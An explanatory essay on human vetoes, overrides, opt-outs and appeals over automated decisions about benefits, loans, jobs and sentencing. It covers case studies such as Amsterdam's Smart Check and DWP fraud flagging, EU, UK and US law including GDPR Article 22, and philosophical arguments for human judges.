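# Human vetoes over automated decisions, and what human judgement adds when outcomes are serious

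## The powers in dispute: veto, override, opt-out and appeal

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that officials, managers or loan officers used to make, such as who gets a loan, keeps a job, receives a benefit or goes home before trial. Strictly, a decision is automated only if software makes it with no human involvement, or only token involvement, in weighing the outcome. Public bodies and companies have adopted such systems largely to save time and money. As the systems have spread, legislators, campaigners and philosophers have argued over a "right to a human decision", the claim that a human must make certain decisions or at least be able to remake them.

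The phrase "human veto" covers several different powers, such as an official's power to discard a computer's recommendation and a claimant's power to prevent a computer from processing her file. The easiest way to tell these powers apart is to follow one application through an office and see where a person could step in.

### One benefit claim, from form to letter

In 2023 Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, software for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation, which caseworkers already did by reading the files. The city described the new procedure in *Researchworthiness*, a public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. Journalists who obtained the model reported the rest in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

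When a resident applied, the city combined the application with its existing records of her address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The software took 15 characteristics from this data, including the number of addresses on file but not gender, nationality or age. It then computed a risk score, which estimated how likely the application was to contain a serious error. The city had fitted the scoring model to the results of 3,400 past investigations.

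A score has no effect until somebody chooses a threshold, the point at which the system switches from one outcome to the other. In Amsterdam, an application that scored high enough was labelled worth investigating. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar arrangement for people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The software flags claims above the threshold and staff review them, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel.

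An enforcement officer checked whether each labelled application deserved an investigation. If it did, a colleague carried one out, with powers to request bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit her home unannounced. That colleague wrote an opinion, and a third employee, in the income support department, granted or refused the claim. Applications without the label went straight to income support, where staff could still refer them for investigation.

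A person could step in at four points along this route. Before the software scored anything, the applicant could ask for a caseworker to screen her file instead, though Amsterdam's plan ruled this out by putting every application through Smart Check. If the software flagged her file, the enforcement officer could drop the flag before the investigation began. The income support employee making the final decision could depart from the score and the investigation's findings. After receiving the decision letter, the applicant could ask someone to review the decision.

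### Two kinds of mistake

Any screening procedure, human or automated, can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a flag on an application that was in order. A false negative is an improper application that passes without a flag. ("Positive" is the statistician's word for a flag; for the applicant it is bad news.)

False positives can harm applicants even when the final decision goes their way, because an investigation can delay money they need and expose their bank records to a stranger. False negatives cost the public money and sometimes harm recipients, who may later have to repay what they received in error. Amsterdam said it checked applications partly to prevent such debts.

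When caseworkers chose which applications to investigate without software, more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the city's own figures. In the pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more of them than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that deserved scrutiny. The city ended the pilot that November.

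A larger system in Britain had run for three years before its error figures came out. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims a DWP system had flagged as potentially high risk were legitimate, and that more than 200,000 people had been wrongly investigated. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the department had justified the national rollout with a pilot in which two-thirds of high-risk cases involved a wrong payment.

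Figures like these are easy to misread, because the share of flags that are wrong differs from the share of honest people who get flagged. When improper applications are rare, even a fairly good detector flags mostly honest people. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applications are improper, and that the software flags 24 of those 30 and 96 of the other 970. (Three per cent is roughly the rate of fraud that Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, cited when it opposed Smart Check.) The software has caught four-fifths of the improper applications and flagged only about one in ten honest applicants, but 96 of its 120 flags, or 80 per cent, are wrong.

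The same arithmetic explains how a government's praise for a system and its critics' condemnation can both be accurate. In the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department estimates that its software is around three times more effective than random selection at identifying fraud risk. If one claim in ten were fraudulent, a tool that effective would still be wrong about seven of every ten people it flagged.

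Raising the threshold spares some honest applicants but lets more improper claims through. The right threshold depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, and the software cannot derive that judgement from the data.

### Who can stop it, when, and in which direction

A veto is a power, held by an official or the person affected, to stop an automated decision from taking effect. Much depends on what happens if the holder does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement in AI, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a required approval to a gate and a veto window to a switch. The gate holds back every decision until somebody opens it, while the switch stops a decision only if somebody acts in time. If an overworked official never gets to a file, the decision is blocked where approval is required but takes effect where the official only has a veto.

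A veto also doesn't settle what happens next. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the most limited form of human control as one where the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it, and halting it produces no output. Its example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. A driver who picks from several routes has more control, and one who shapes the plan from the start has more still. In a benefits system, halting a decision to end someone's payments keeps the payments going, but halting the refusal of a new claim leaves the applicant with nothing until someone makes another decision.

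That further step is an override, in which an official replaces the system's recommendation with a different decision. The official can grant what the score counted against or refuse what it supported.

An opt-out is a choice, made beforehand, to have a human decide instead of a system. The person opting out chooses who will decide without knowing how either would treat her. An appeal is a request, made after the decision, for someone with the power to change it to look at it again. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a simple case in which a bank's website automatically refuses a customer a loan, and the customer can then phone to have a human reconsider.

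The public often confuses these two powers. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy law, cites a study by Kaushik and colleagues in which many people wrongly believed that European data protection law's right concerning automated decisions let them opt out in advance. Lawyers have also found the wording hard to interpret. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reads the provision as an opt-out on its face, and observes that a right to a human decision could equally take the form of an appeal.

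| Power | Who holds it | When it applies | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | An official or the person affected | Before the decision takes effect | Cancel an outcome (one-way) |
| Override | An official | Before the decision takes effect | Replace any outcome with another (two-way) |
| Opt-out | The person affected | Before the software scores the case | Change the decision-maker, with the outcome unknown |
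| Appeal | The person affected asks, an official decides | After the decision | Change any outcome on paper; in practice, mostly bad ones |

The last column matters because a one-way power to cancel harmful outcomes can remove false positives but can never catch a false negative, and each time its holder cancels a correct flag, that creates one. If an official cancelled half of the 120 flags in the example above without reading them, 60 would remain, of which on average 48 would be wrong. The share of wrong flags would still be 80 per cent, and the number of improper claims missed would rise from 6 to 18. A veto improves accuracy only if the person using it can tell the wrong flags from the right ones. Someone who thinks a wrongful investigation is far worse than a wrongful payment might still accept more missed claims in return for fewer wrongful investigations.

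Appeals are skewed in the same direction, but for a different reason. People don't contest payments they should not have received, so an office that learns about its errors only from appeals will miss those made in the claimant's favour.

Some proposals ban machines from particular kinds of decision rather than giving anyone a power over individual cases. *The right to human decision*, which surveys the versions that governments have endorsed, counts such a ban as a separate form of the right, alongside the opt-out and the right to contest a decision before a human reviewer.

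### Deciding and advising

Amsterdam said that Smart Check made no decisions, writing in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry that "The algorithm only advises". The DWP has made the same claim about its own software, telling Civil Service World that "Real people always make the final call" (*What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

In principle, a system decides if its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes, and advises if nothing happens until a person adopts the output. Engineers and regulators usually call the advisory arrangement a "human in the loop", though many apply the term more loosely to anyone with the power to change an output.

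A formal power to override a computer can make little difference in practice, as happened in Poland. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on 24 data points. The group determined what help a person could apply for, and the third group, around 30 per cent of the total, got very little. Clerks had the final say, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they rejected the computer's classification in just under 1 case in 100.

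The rate at which officials agree with a system does not by itself show whether the software or the officials made the decisions. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a conscientious official who examines every file will agree with it 99 times, and an official who signs without looking will agree 100 times. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to learn what each would have done had the score been wrong, which requires cases with a known right answer or evidence of how the officials worked.

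For Poland there is some evidence of the latter kind, and it suggests that clerks often signed without looking. They mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, so their near-total acceptance of its results is weak evidence that they trusted it. But practice varied, even with the same software and the same law. AlgorithmWatch describes many areas where the computer's result was in effect the final decision, others where it was one part of a wider assessment, and some cases in which staff adjusted the outcome to suit the unemployed person.

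The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, addresses this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions that follow a system's recommendations and proposes, as a working rule, that where staff rely heavily on a system's output, the organisation should treat the system as if it ran on its own. One of its examples is a risk tool that police in Durham, in the north of England, used from 2017. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Baum and Laux reach a compatible view through a different argument. They argue that when a process requires a clerk's click, the clerk is a necessary part of it but provides no oversight if they click without judging.

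"The decision" is also rarely a single event. Smart Check could not refuse anyone a benefit, but it sorted applicants into those whom enforcement staff would examine and those whom they would probably never see. An investigation is serious for the person under it, whatever the outcome. A system can therefore advise on who receives a benefit while largely deciding who comes under suspicion. People also take part in fully automated processes, because they choose the data, the target and the threshold. Huq concludes that arguments about human decisions are really arguments about when a human takes part.

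### What the disagreement is about

The dispute is about who should have the last word when a decision could do someone serious harm, and what a person adds that software leaves out when weighing the consequences. These are separate questions. A reviewer might add nothing to the accuracy of decisions and still be the right person to answer for them. A caseworker might notice things that no database holds, but do more good by feeding them into a system than by overruling it.

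Some people hold that humans must make certain decisions, however well the software performs. Amnesty International and some welfare recipients in the Netherlands take this view of social services. So does Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check. He doubts that a city can legitimately judge what its citizens will do from data about people's past behaviour.

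Others argue that governments owe people the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it perverse that lawmakers insist most firmly on a human where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in such fields.

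A third camp would let software decide, provided that anyone it harms can get reasons and a genuine appeal. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) supports part of this view. It argues that the right to contest must cover every life-changing automated decision, but it does not argue that an appeal is sufficient.

These camps disagree partly about what it means to take an outcome seriously. If it means giving a grave mistake its proper weight, a programmer can write that weight into the threshold. But a threshold may be the wrong kind of thing for the job if taking an outcome seriously means appreciating what a refusal will do to a particular person's life, and answering for it. The other disagreements are largely factual: whether people weigh serious outcomes better than machines do, whether officials who override a system improve its decisions or make them worse, why reviewers approve so much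 of what they see, and whether appeals reach the people who were wronged or only those with the time and knowledge to lodge one.

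## What rights over automated decisions the law grants

The oldest legal limits on automated decisions date from the 1970s, and the best-known one now in force is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Other legislators have since loosened Article 22 or written narrower rules for employers and insurers. Under most of these laws, people's rights depend on whether a human took part in the decision, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much a human must do to count as taking part.

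### From a French statute to Article 22

France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from using an automated profile of someone as the basis for a decision that assessed that person's conduct. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea from this law to a 1995 EU directive, which gave people throughout the Union a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The directive made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept the right, added consent as a third exception and strengthened the safeguards.

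Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit has legal effects. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, and the GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

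Even when all three conditions hold, an organisation may automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, in an automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

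The exception for legal authorisation matters most to people who deal with the state. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require human intervention to be one of them. Germany's law on administrative procedure, for example, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if legislation permits it and the official has no discretion in the matter. Police and criminal courts fall outside the GDPR. A separate 2016 directive covers them and forbids harmful decisions made solely by software unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

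Lawyers long disagreed over whether Article 22 is a right that people must invoke or a ban that binds organisations regardless. The wording, a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, supports the first reading, and Huq read it that way, describing the provision as an opt-out. The EU's data protection authorities chose the second reading in their 2017 guidelines, and the EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2023. If Article 22 is a ban, a company breaks the law by automating a serious decision without a valid exception, even if the people affected never object or find out.

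### When a score is the decision

The court's 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the risk scores to lenders. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that only its clients made decisions.

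On 7 December 2023 the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain the score to the applicant without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her.

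The ruling weakens the defence that software "only advises", which is common among public bodies too. It could also apply beyond credit. If Amsterdam's enforcement officers had drawn strongly on Smart Check's scores, a resident might have argued that the score was a decision to investigate her. She would still have had to show that an investigation affects a person as significantly as a refused loan. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle that question or specify how much reliance counts as strong.

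A second credit case settled what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's finances too weak. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually used in the assessment. Providing a complicated formula would not satisfy this duty, because few people could understand it, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must now show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

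That May, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. Rijo notes that most people discover that software made a decision about them by using the GDPR's right of access to their own data.

### How much a human must do

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations can try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Under the 2017 guidelines, a token review does not count. The test is meaningful human involvement, which requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Two sets of proceedings against Uber show how the test works. In one, the company pointed to human reviewers, and in the other, according to the regulator, there were none.

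In the earlier case, drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters, after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspected fraud, and that employees in a specialist risk team then investigated and decided. A lower court accepted this account in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it, holding that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had, and nothing indicated that any of them had talked to the drivers before the company closed their accounts.

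So an organisation that relies on its reviewers has to be able to show what they did, not just name a team or prove that somebody clicked a button. A reviewer's training and the conversations she did or didn't have are also better evidence of whether she examined a file than a high rate of agreement like that of the Polish clerks.

In the second set of proceedings, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger sanction on Uber, a fine of 824,990,000 euros announced on 21 August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated them if the low reviews persisted. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated. The authority found that Uber made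 these decisions without human involvement and did not tell drivers enough about them.

The case covered 2018 to 2022 and began when 171 French drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Ligue complained to the French regulator, which passed the matter to the Dutch one. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, on its reasoning: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The fine was about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover, a little under half the legal maximum. The authority did not say how it divided the fine between the automated decisions and the poor information. It reports that Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

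Under this test, Article 22 guarantees human involvement either in the original decision or in a later review, but not in both. If a bank employs a careful reviewer with real authority, its refusal no longer counts as an automated decision, and Article 22 gives the customer no right to contest it. She can still request access to her data and use any complaint procedure that the bank or national law provides.

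### Britain changes the default and Brussels hesitates

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. EU law forbids significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas British law now permits them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An employer that rejects job applicants by software, for example, no longer has to show that a contract requires it or that the applicants consented. Britain keeps the stricter approach for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

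The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package of amendments. Its text recast Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which organisations may automate decisions. It also widened the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract. Regulators had read "necessary" narrowly, so a lender that could have used a human would struggle to argue that it needed software. Under the Commission's wording, the exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

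The Council, which represents member states' governments, at first resisted the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop them. A later draft brought some of them back. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, restored the "right not to be subject" wording, but its preamble still stated that the fact that a human could take a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it.

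The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mentions no change to Article 22, although a summary could easily omit a line in the preamble. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused after a dispute inside its largest group. Article 22 therefore still applies as it did in 2018.

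Another part of the package could matter as much to people who want to challenge a decision. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission's text would let organisations refuse or charge for access requests they judged abusive. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

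### Duties on those who build and use the systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. Software counts as high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Developers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

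These duties do not apply yet. According to Rijo, a regulation adopted in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems that product safety law covers. When they do apply, the power to override the system will belong to the organisation's staff, while the person affected will have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

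A 2024 directive gives platform workers stronger protection by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their accounts. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. Unlike Article 22, the directive makes no exception for contract or consent, so a platform could not defend deactivations like those in the Uber case by citing its terms of service.

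### American rules by state and subject

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22, so people's rights depend on where they live and what the decision is about. California's privacy regulator has written the nearest equivalent. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must notify people before using software to replace human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. People can ask how the software was used on them and, in principle, opt out.

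California's test for human involvement resembles Europe's. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. However, the right to opt out has large exceptions. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, and some hiring and work-allocation systems are exempt if they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

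A second Californian law, SB 947, covers firing and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) summarises its terms. Employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on software, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other material, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, the employer may not use it.

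SB 947 requires somebody to find supporting evidence before the employer acts, which in Baum and Laux's terms is a gate rather than a switch. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. Under SB 947, that power would not be enough if supervisors left it unused.

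Under SB 947, a worker receives notice only after the decision and can then request a description of the data the employer used. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that would have required notice in advance. Workers cannot sue under SB 947. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that promised people an appeal with human review where technically feasible, then replaced it with the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. The state's Department of Law issued draft rules under the new Act on 6 October 2026. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed on the draft, explains why applicants need specific information. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If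 she learns that the employer's records credited her with four months of relevant experience when the job required twelve, she can check the record or dispute the criterion. Thornhill also proposed protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and records of what the human reviewer considered. The rules are not final.

Several states have gone further for health insurance. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and that person must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent judgement. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. These laws restrict only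 decisions against the patient, so an insurer may still let software approve a claim.

### Who can stop a decision

Of the powers described in the previous section, these laws mostly give the individual an appeal and give the veto or override to someone who works for the organisation.

| Law | What the affected person can do | Who can stop the decision before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Obtain human intervention and contest, if the ground is contract or consent | The person, but only by withholding consent where consent is the ground |
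| UK rules since February 2026 | Make representations, obtain human intervention and contest | Nobody, unless the organisation chooses to involve a human |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Ask for an explanation | The organisation's overseer |
| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | Opt out, or appeal where the business offers that instead | The person, where no exception applies |
| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | Request a description of the data after the decision | The employer's reviewer |
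| Clinician-decides laws | Use the insurer's ordinary appeals | The insurer's clinician |

Two entries come close to giving the individual a veto. Under the GDPR, a person can refuse consent, and if the organisation has no other legal ground, it may not automate the decision. But the organisation chooses its ground, and it does not need consent if it can rely on a contract or a statute. Similarly, a business can avoid California's opt-out by offering an appeal instead. Both rights change only who makes the decision, and do not let a person cancel a refusal or dismissal that she thinks is wrong.

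Timing also limits the right to human intervention. Article 22 does not suspend a decision while a human reviews it, so a driver whose account is closed earns nothing from the app in the meantime. A regulator can punish an unlawful decision, but the Dutch authority's fine came four years after the last deactivation it covered.

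## The case for a human decision

Legislators wrote most of these laws on the assumption that a human decision is worth having. This assumption is easy to defend if people catch software's mistakes, but only evidence can show whether they do. Several philosophers and lawyers defend human decisions on grounds that would still apply if software were just as accurate as people. In their view, a person facing a prison sentence or the refusal of a treatment is owed more than a correct decision.

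Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of choosing a life partner. People have a reason to choose well, but also a reason to choose for themselves, even if a parent or a government data analyst has better judgement. The law professor Eugene Volokh rejects this reasoning when it is applied to courts. He would let software replace judges if a panel of expert lawyers found its written judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges, because "what matters is the result, not the process".

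The example shows that process can matter, but it doesn't show that a judge should be human. Someone choosing a partner decides for herself, but a defendant doesn't, whether the judge is a person or a machine. Defenders of human decisions therefore have to explain what a human decider gives the person affected.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), looks at decisions by people who already have duties to the person affected, such as a doctor's duties to a patient or a judge's to a defendant. Her main argument has four steps:

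1. People owe one another recognition respect, a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. It means treating someone as a person whose standing must be taken into account, whatever her merits.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, showing this respect takes more than reaching the right answer. Somebody has to appreciate what the decision means for that particular life and take it on as their own. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".
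3. Software cannot do this. It can pursue goals and respond to its surroundings, but it cannot take moral responsibility for a judgement.
4. A patient or defendant whose case goes to software therefore misses out on respect that others owe her, even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion.

A doctor who merely reads out a program's conclusion does not satisfy the second step, because she has not endorsed that conclusion. The third step depends on whether a program could ever appreciate what is at stake, which is a separate dispute. Susienka argues that even if it could, a program would still lack the relationship that gives a doctor duties to her patient.

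Susienka also objects that software judges people by statistics. "I deserve a judgment about my case", she writes, not a report about people who resemble her in a few respects. This is a weaker point. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, observes that judges rely on the same sort of generalisation when they pass sentence, often without realising it. Doctors also consult survival rates. Susienka's main argument doesn't depend on this objection, since it concerns whether somebody endorses the decision, not where the information came from.

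A harder objection is that software might treat people as equals more reliably than judges do. If one program sentenced everybody, no defendant would suffer for a judge's prejudice. Susienka replies that such a court would treat everyone the same without recognising anyone. That may be right, but a defendant from a group that judges have long mistreated could reasonably prefer a program that doesn't recognise her to a judge who despises her. Susienka accepts this, and would let such people have an AI judge if they want one. Her argument therefore supports a claim to a human judge, which the person affected can waive.

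The other half of Susienka's case concerns the people who hand decisions over. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy depends on citizens feeling "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who must impose a harsh penalty on the defendant in front of her has a chance to ask whether the penalty should exist. Susienka mentions people who disobeyed the Fugitive Slave Act and juries that refused to convict. She argues that officials who stop making such judgements lose the ability to make them, which diminishes their own dignity.

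A critic could answer that if software gave fairer sentences, it would be wrong to withhold them from defendants for the sake of judges' consciences. Susienka can reply that the loss falls on everyone who lives under laws that nobody has to confront. This is a prediction about how habits and institutions would change, and she supports it with philosophical argument but no direct evidence. It also fits awkwardly with her concession, because a defendant can waive the respect she is owed but not a loss that her choice imposes on judges and fellow citizens.

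### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) base their argument on the decider's position, not her state of mind. They hold that people who judge should themselves be liable to be judged, a condition they call role-reversibility. They argue that judgement in a democracy should be a form of self-rule, which is possible only if the person judging could one day be judged and can think "there but for the grace of god". A program cannot be judged in this way, so in their view it should not replace human judges even if it decides better.

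The two scholars take the criminal jury as their model because jurors live under the same law they apply. They suggest that a legal system will be ready for robot jurors when robots can also be put on trial.

This argument has an advantage over Susienka's because nobody has to know what the decider is thinking. That is also a weakness, since a juror who daydreams through the trial still meets the condition, and it is hard to see what the defendant gains from being judged by a fellow citizen who is not listening.

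In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end might be to discourage cruelty by making judges subject to the severity they impose. A program has no desire to be cruel, and the legislators who set its penalties could still be prosecuted under them. On this view, role-reversibility is necessary for human judges but may not be for AI judges.

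Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, maintain that role-reversibility is a reason for human decisions whatever the consequences, even if machines do better by every measure of results. They add that it encourages mercy. The two claims are in tension. If role-reversibility matters because it produces mercy, Ebrahimi Afrouzi can ask again whether something else would produce it. The argument that it matters in itself rests on an intuition about self-rule that he doesn't share.

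The argument that people should be judged by someone who could face the same judgement is strong for juries but much weaker for the offices that handle loans, benefits and visas. Much human decision-making already fails to meet this condition. A citizen who rules on asylum claims will never seek asylum in her own country, and a welfare officer with a secure job may never need the benefit she refuses.

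### Who condemns the offender

The philosopher Isaac Taylor makes a narrower argument about criminal sentences. He builds on Joel Feinberg's view that punishment expresses a community's disapproval, and thinks the act of sentencing does too. A judge who gives a long sentence conveys to the offender how wrong the act was, and to the victim that the community takes it seriously. For this to happen, someone with the standing to speak for the community has to do the condemning in public.

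Taylor imagines two judges. Judge Judy weighs every case herself, while Judge Joe always adopts the sentence recommended by a program that is as good at sentencing as Judy is. Joe is responsible for his decision to defer, but in Taylor's view he is not the author of any particular sentence. If the program turned out to have a hidden racial bias, its biased sentences would not reflect Joe's values. By the same reasoning, when Joe gives one burglar a longer sentence than another, he is not expressing the opinion that the first burglary was worse.

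Taylor's argument does not require a judge to decide every sentence, because the people who design a sentencing program could do the condemning in advance, by building it to give longer sentences for worse crimes. They would have to act on behalf of the political community, as the staff of a public agency might. Employees of a private company would qualify only under close public control. This principle, which Taylor calls "meaningful public control", would be hard to satisfy with a program that learned its own rules from data and whose designers could not foresee or explain its results.

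In a 2024 reply, Jesper Ryberg, a Danish philosopher of law, doubts that sentencing has to condemn anyone, since the conviction and the punishment may do that already. He also doubts that Joe fails to condemn, since Joe has heard the evidence and announces the sentence in open court. In some countries the law fixes the fine for a minor shoplifting offence, and a judge who imposes it can surely still condemn the theft. Ryberg also compares Joe to a president who apologises to victims of state wrongdoing and lets an algorithm calculate their compensation. He argues that the calculation would not undo the apology.

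The fixed fine shows that a judge can condemn without choosing the penalty. However, it fits Taylor's weaker principle fairly well, because a legislature chose the amount on the public's behalf. The apology is a less exact parallel, because compensation only accompanies an apology, whereas the length of a sentence is part of the message. If nobody acting for the public chose the length, nobody chose how strongly to condemn. Taylor answers Ryberg's opening doubt less well, because he doesn't show that sentencing adds anything to the condemnation already in the verdict and the punishment.

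Whoever wins this exchange, the argument does not extend to most automated decisions. A bank that refuses a loan condemns nobody.

### Someone to answer for the decision

A more familiar argument is that somebody must be answerable when a decision is wrong. In its simplest form, this doesn't require a human decision, because companies and governments can correct mistakes, pay compensation and accept punishment for what their systems do. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, could fine Uber without finding an employee who had closed the drivers' accounts.

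Tasioulas defends a more demanding version that applies even when the decision is right. He argues that law should respect people's capacity to reason and to act on their reasons. A human judge uses the same capacity. She commits herself to following the law, to applying it faithfully and to the view that it requires this result in this case, so the losing party can ask her to defend those commitments. A program makes no commitments, so nobody can hold it answerable in this way.

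He thinks this kind of answerability is valuable in itself. People seek their day in court even when they expect to lose, and a litigant can strongly disagree with a judge and still value that she took responsibility for the ruling.

Being answerable also involves giving the reasons that produced the decision. Tasioulas cites an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. It was usually right, but the snow did not justify its answers. He also mentions Lex Machina, a system that predicts the results of patent lawsuits from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. A second program could write a sound legal justification for such a prediction, but Tasioulas calls such justifications fool's gold because they played no part in producing the result. Some of this criticism also applies to human judges. Donohue points out that American federal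 judges need not explain a sentence in depth, which makes the judge "quite nearly the same black box" as the algorithm. A judge can at least be asked to explain further and to stand by her explanation.

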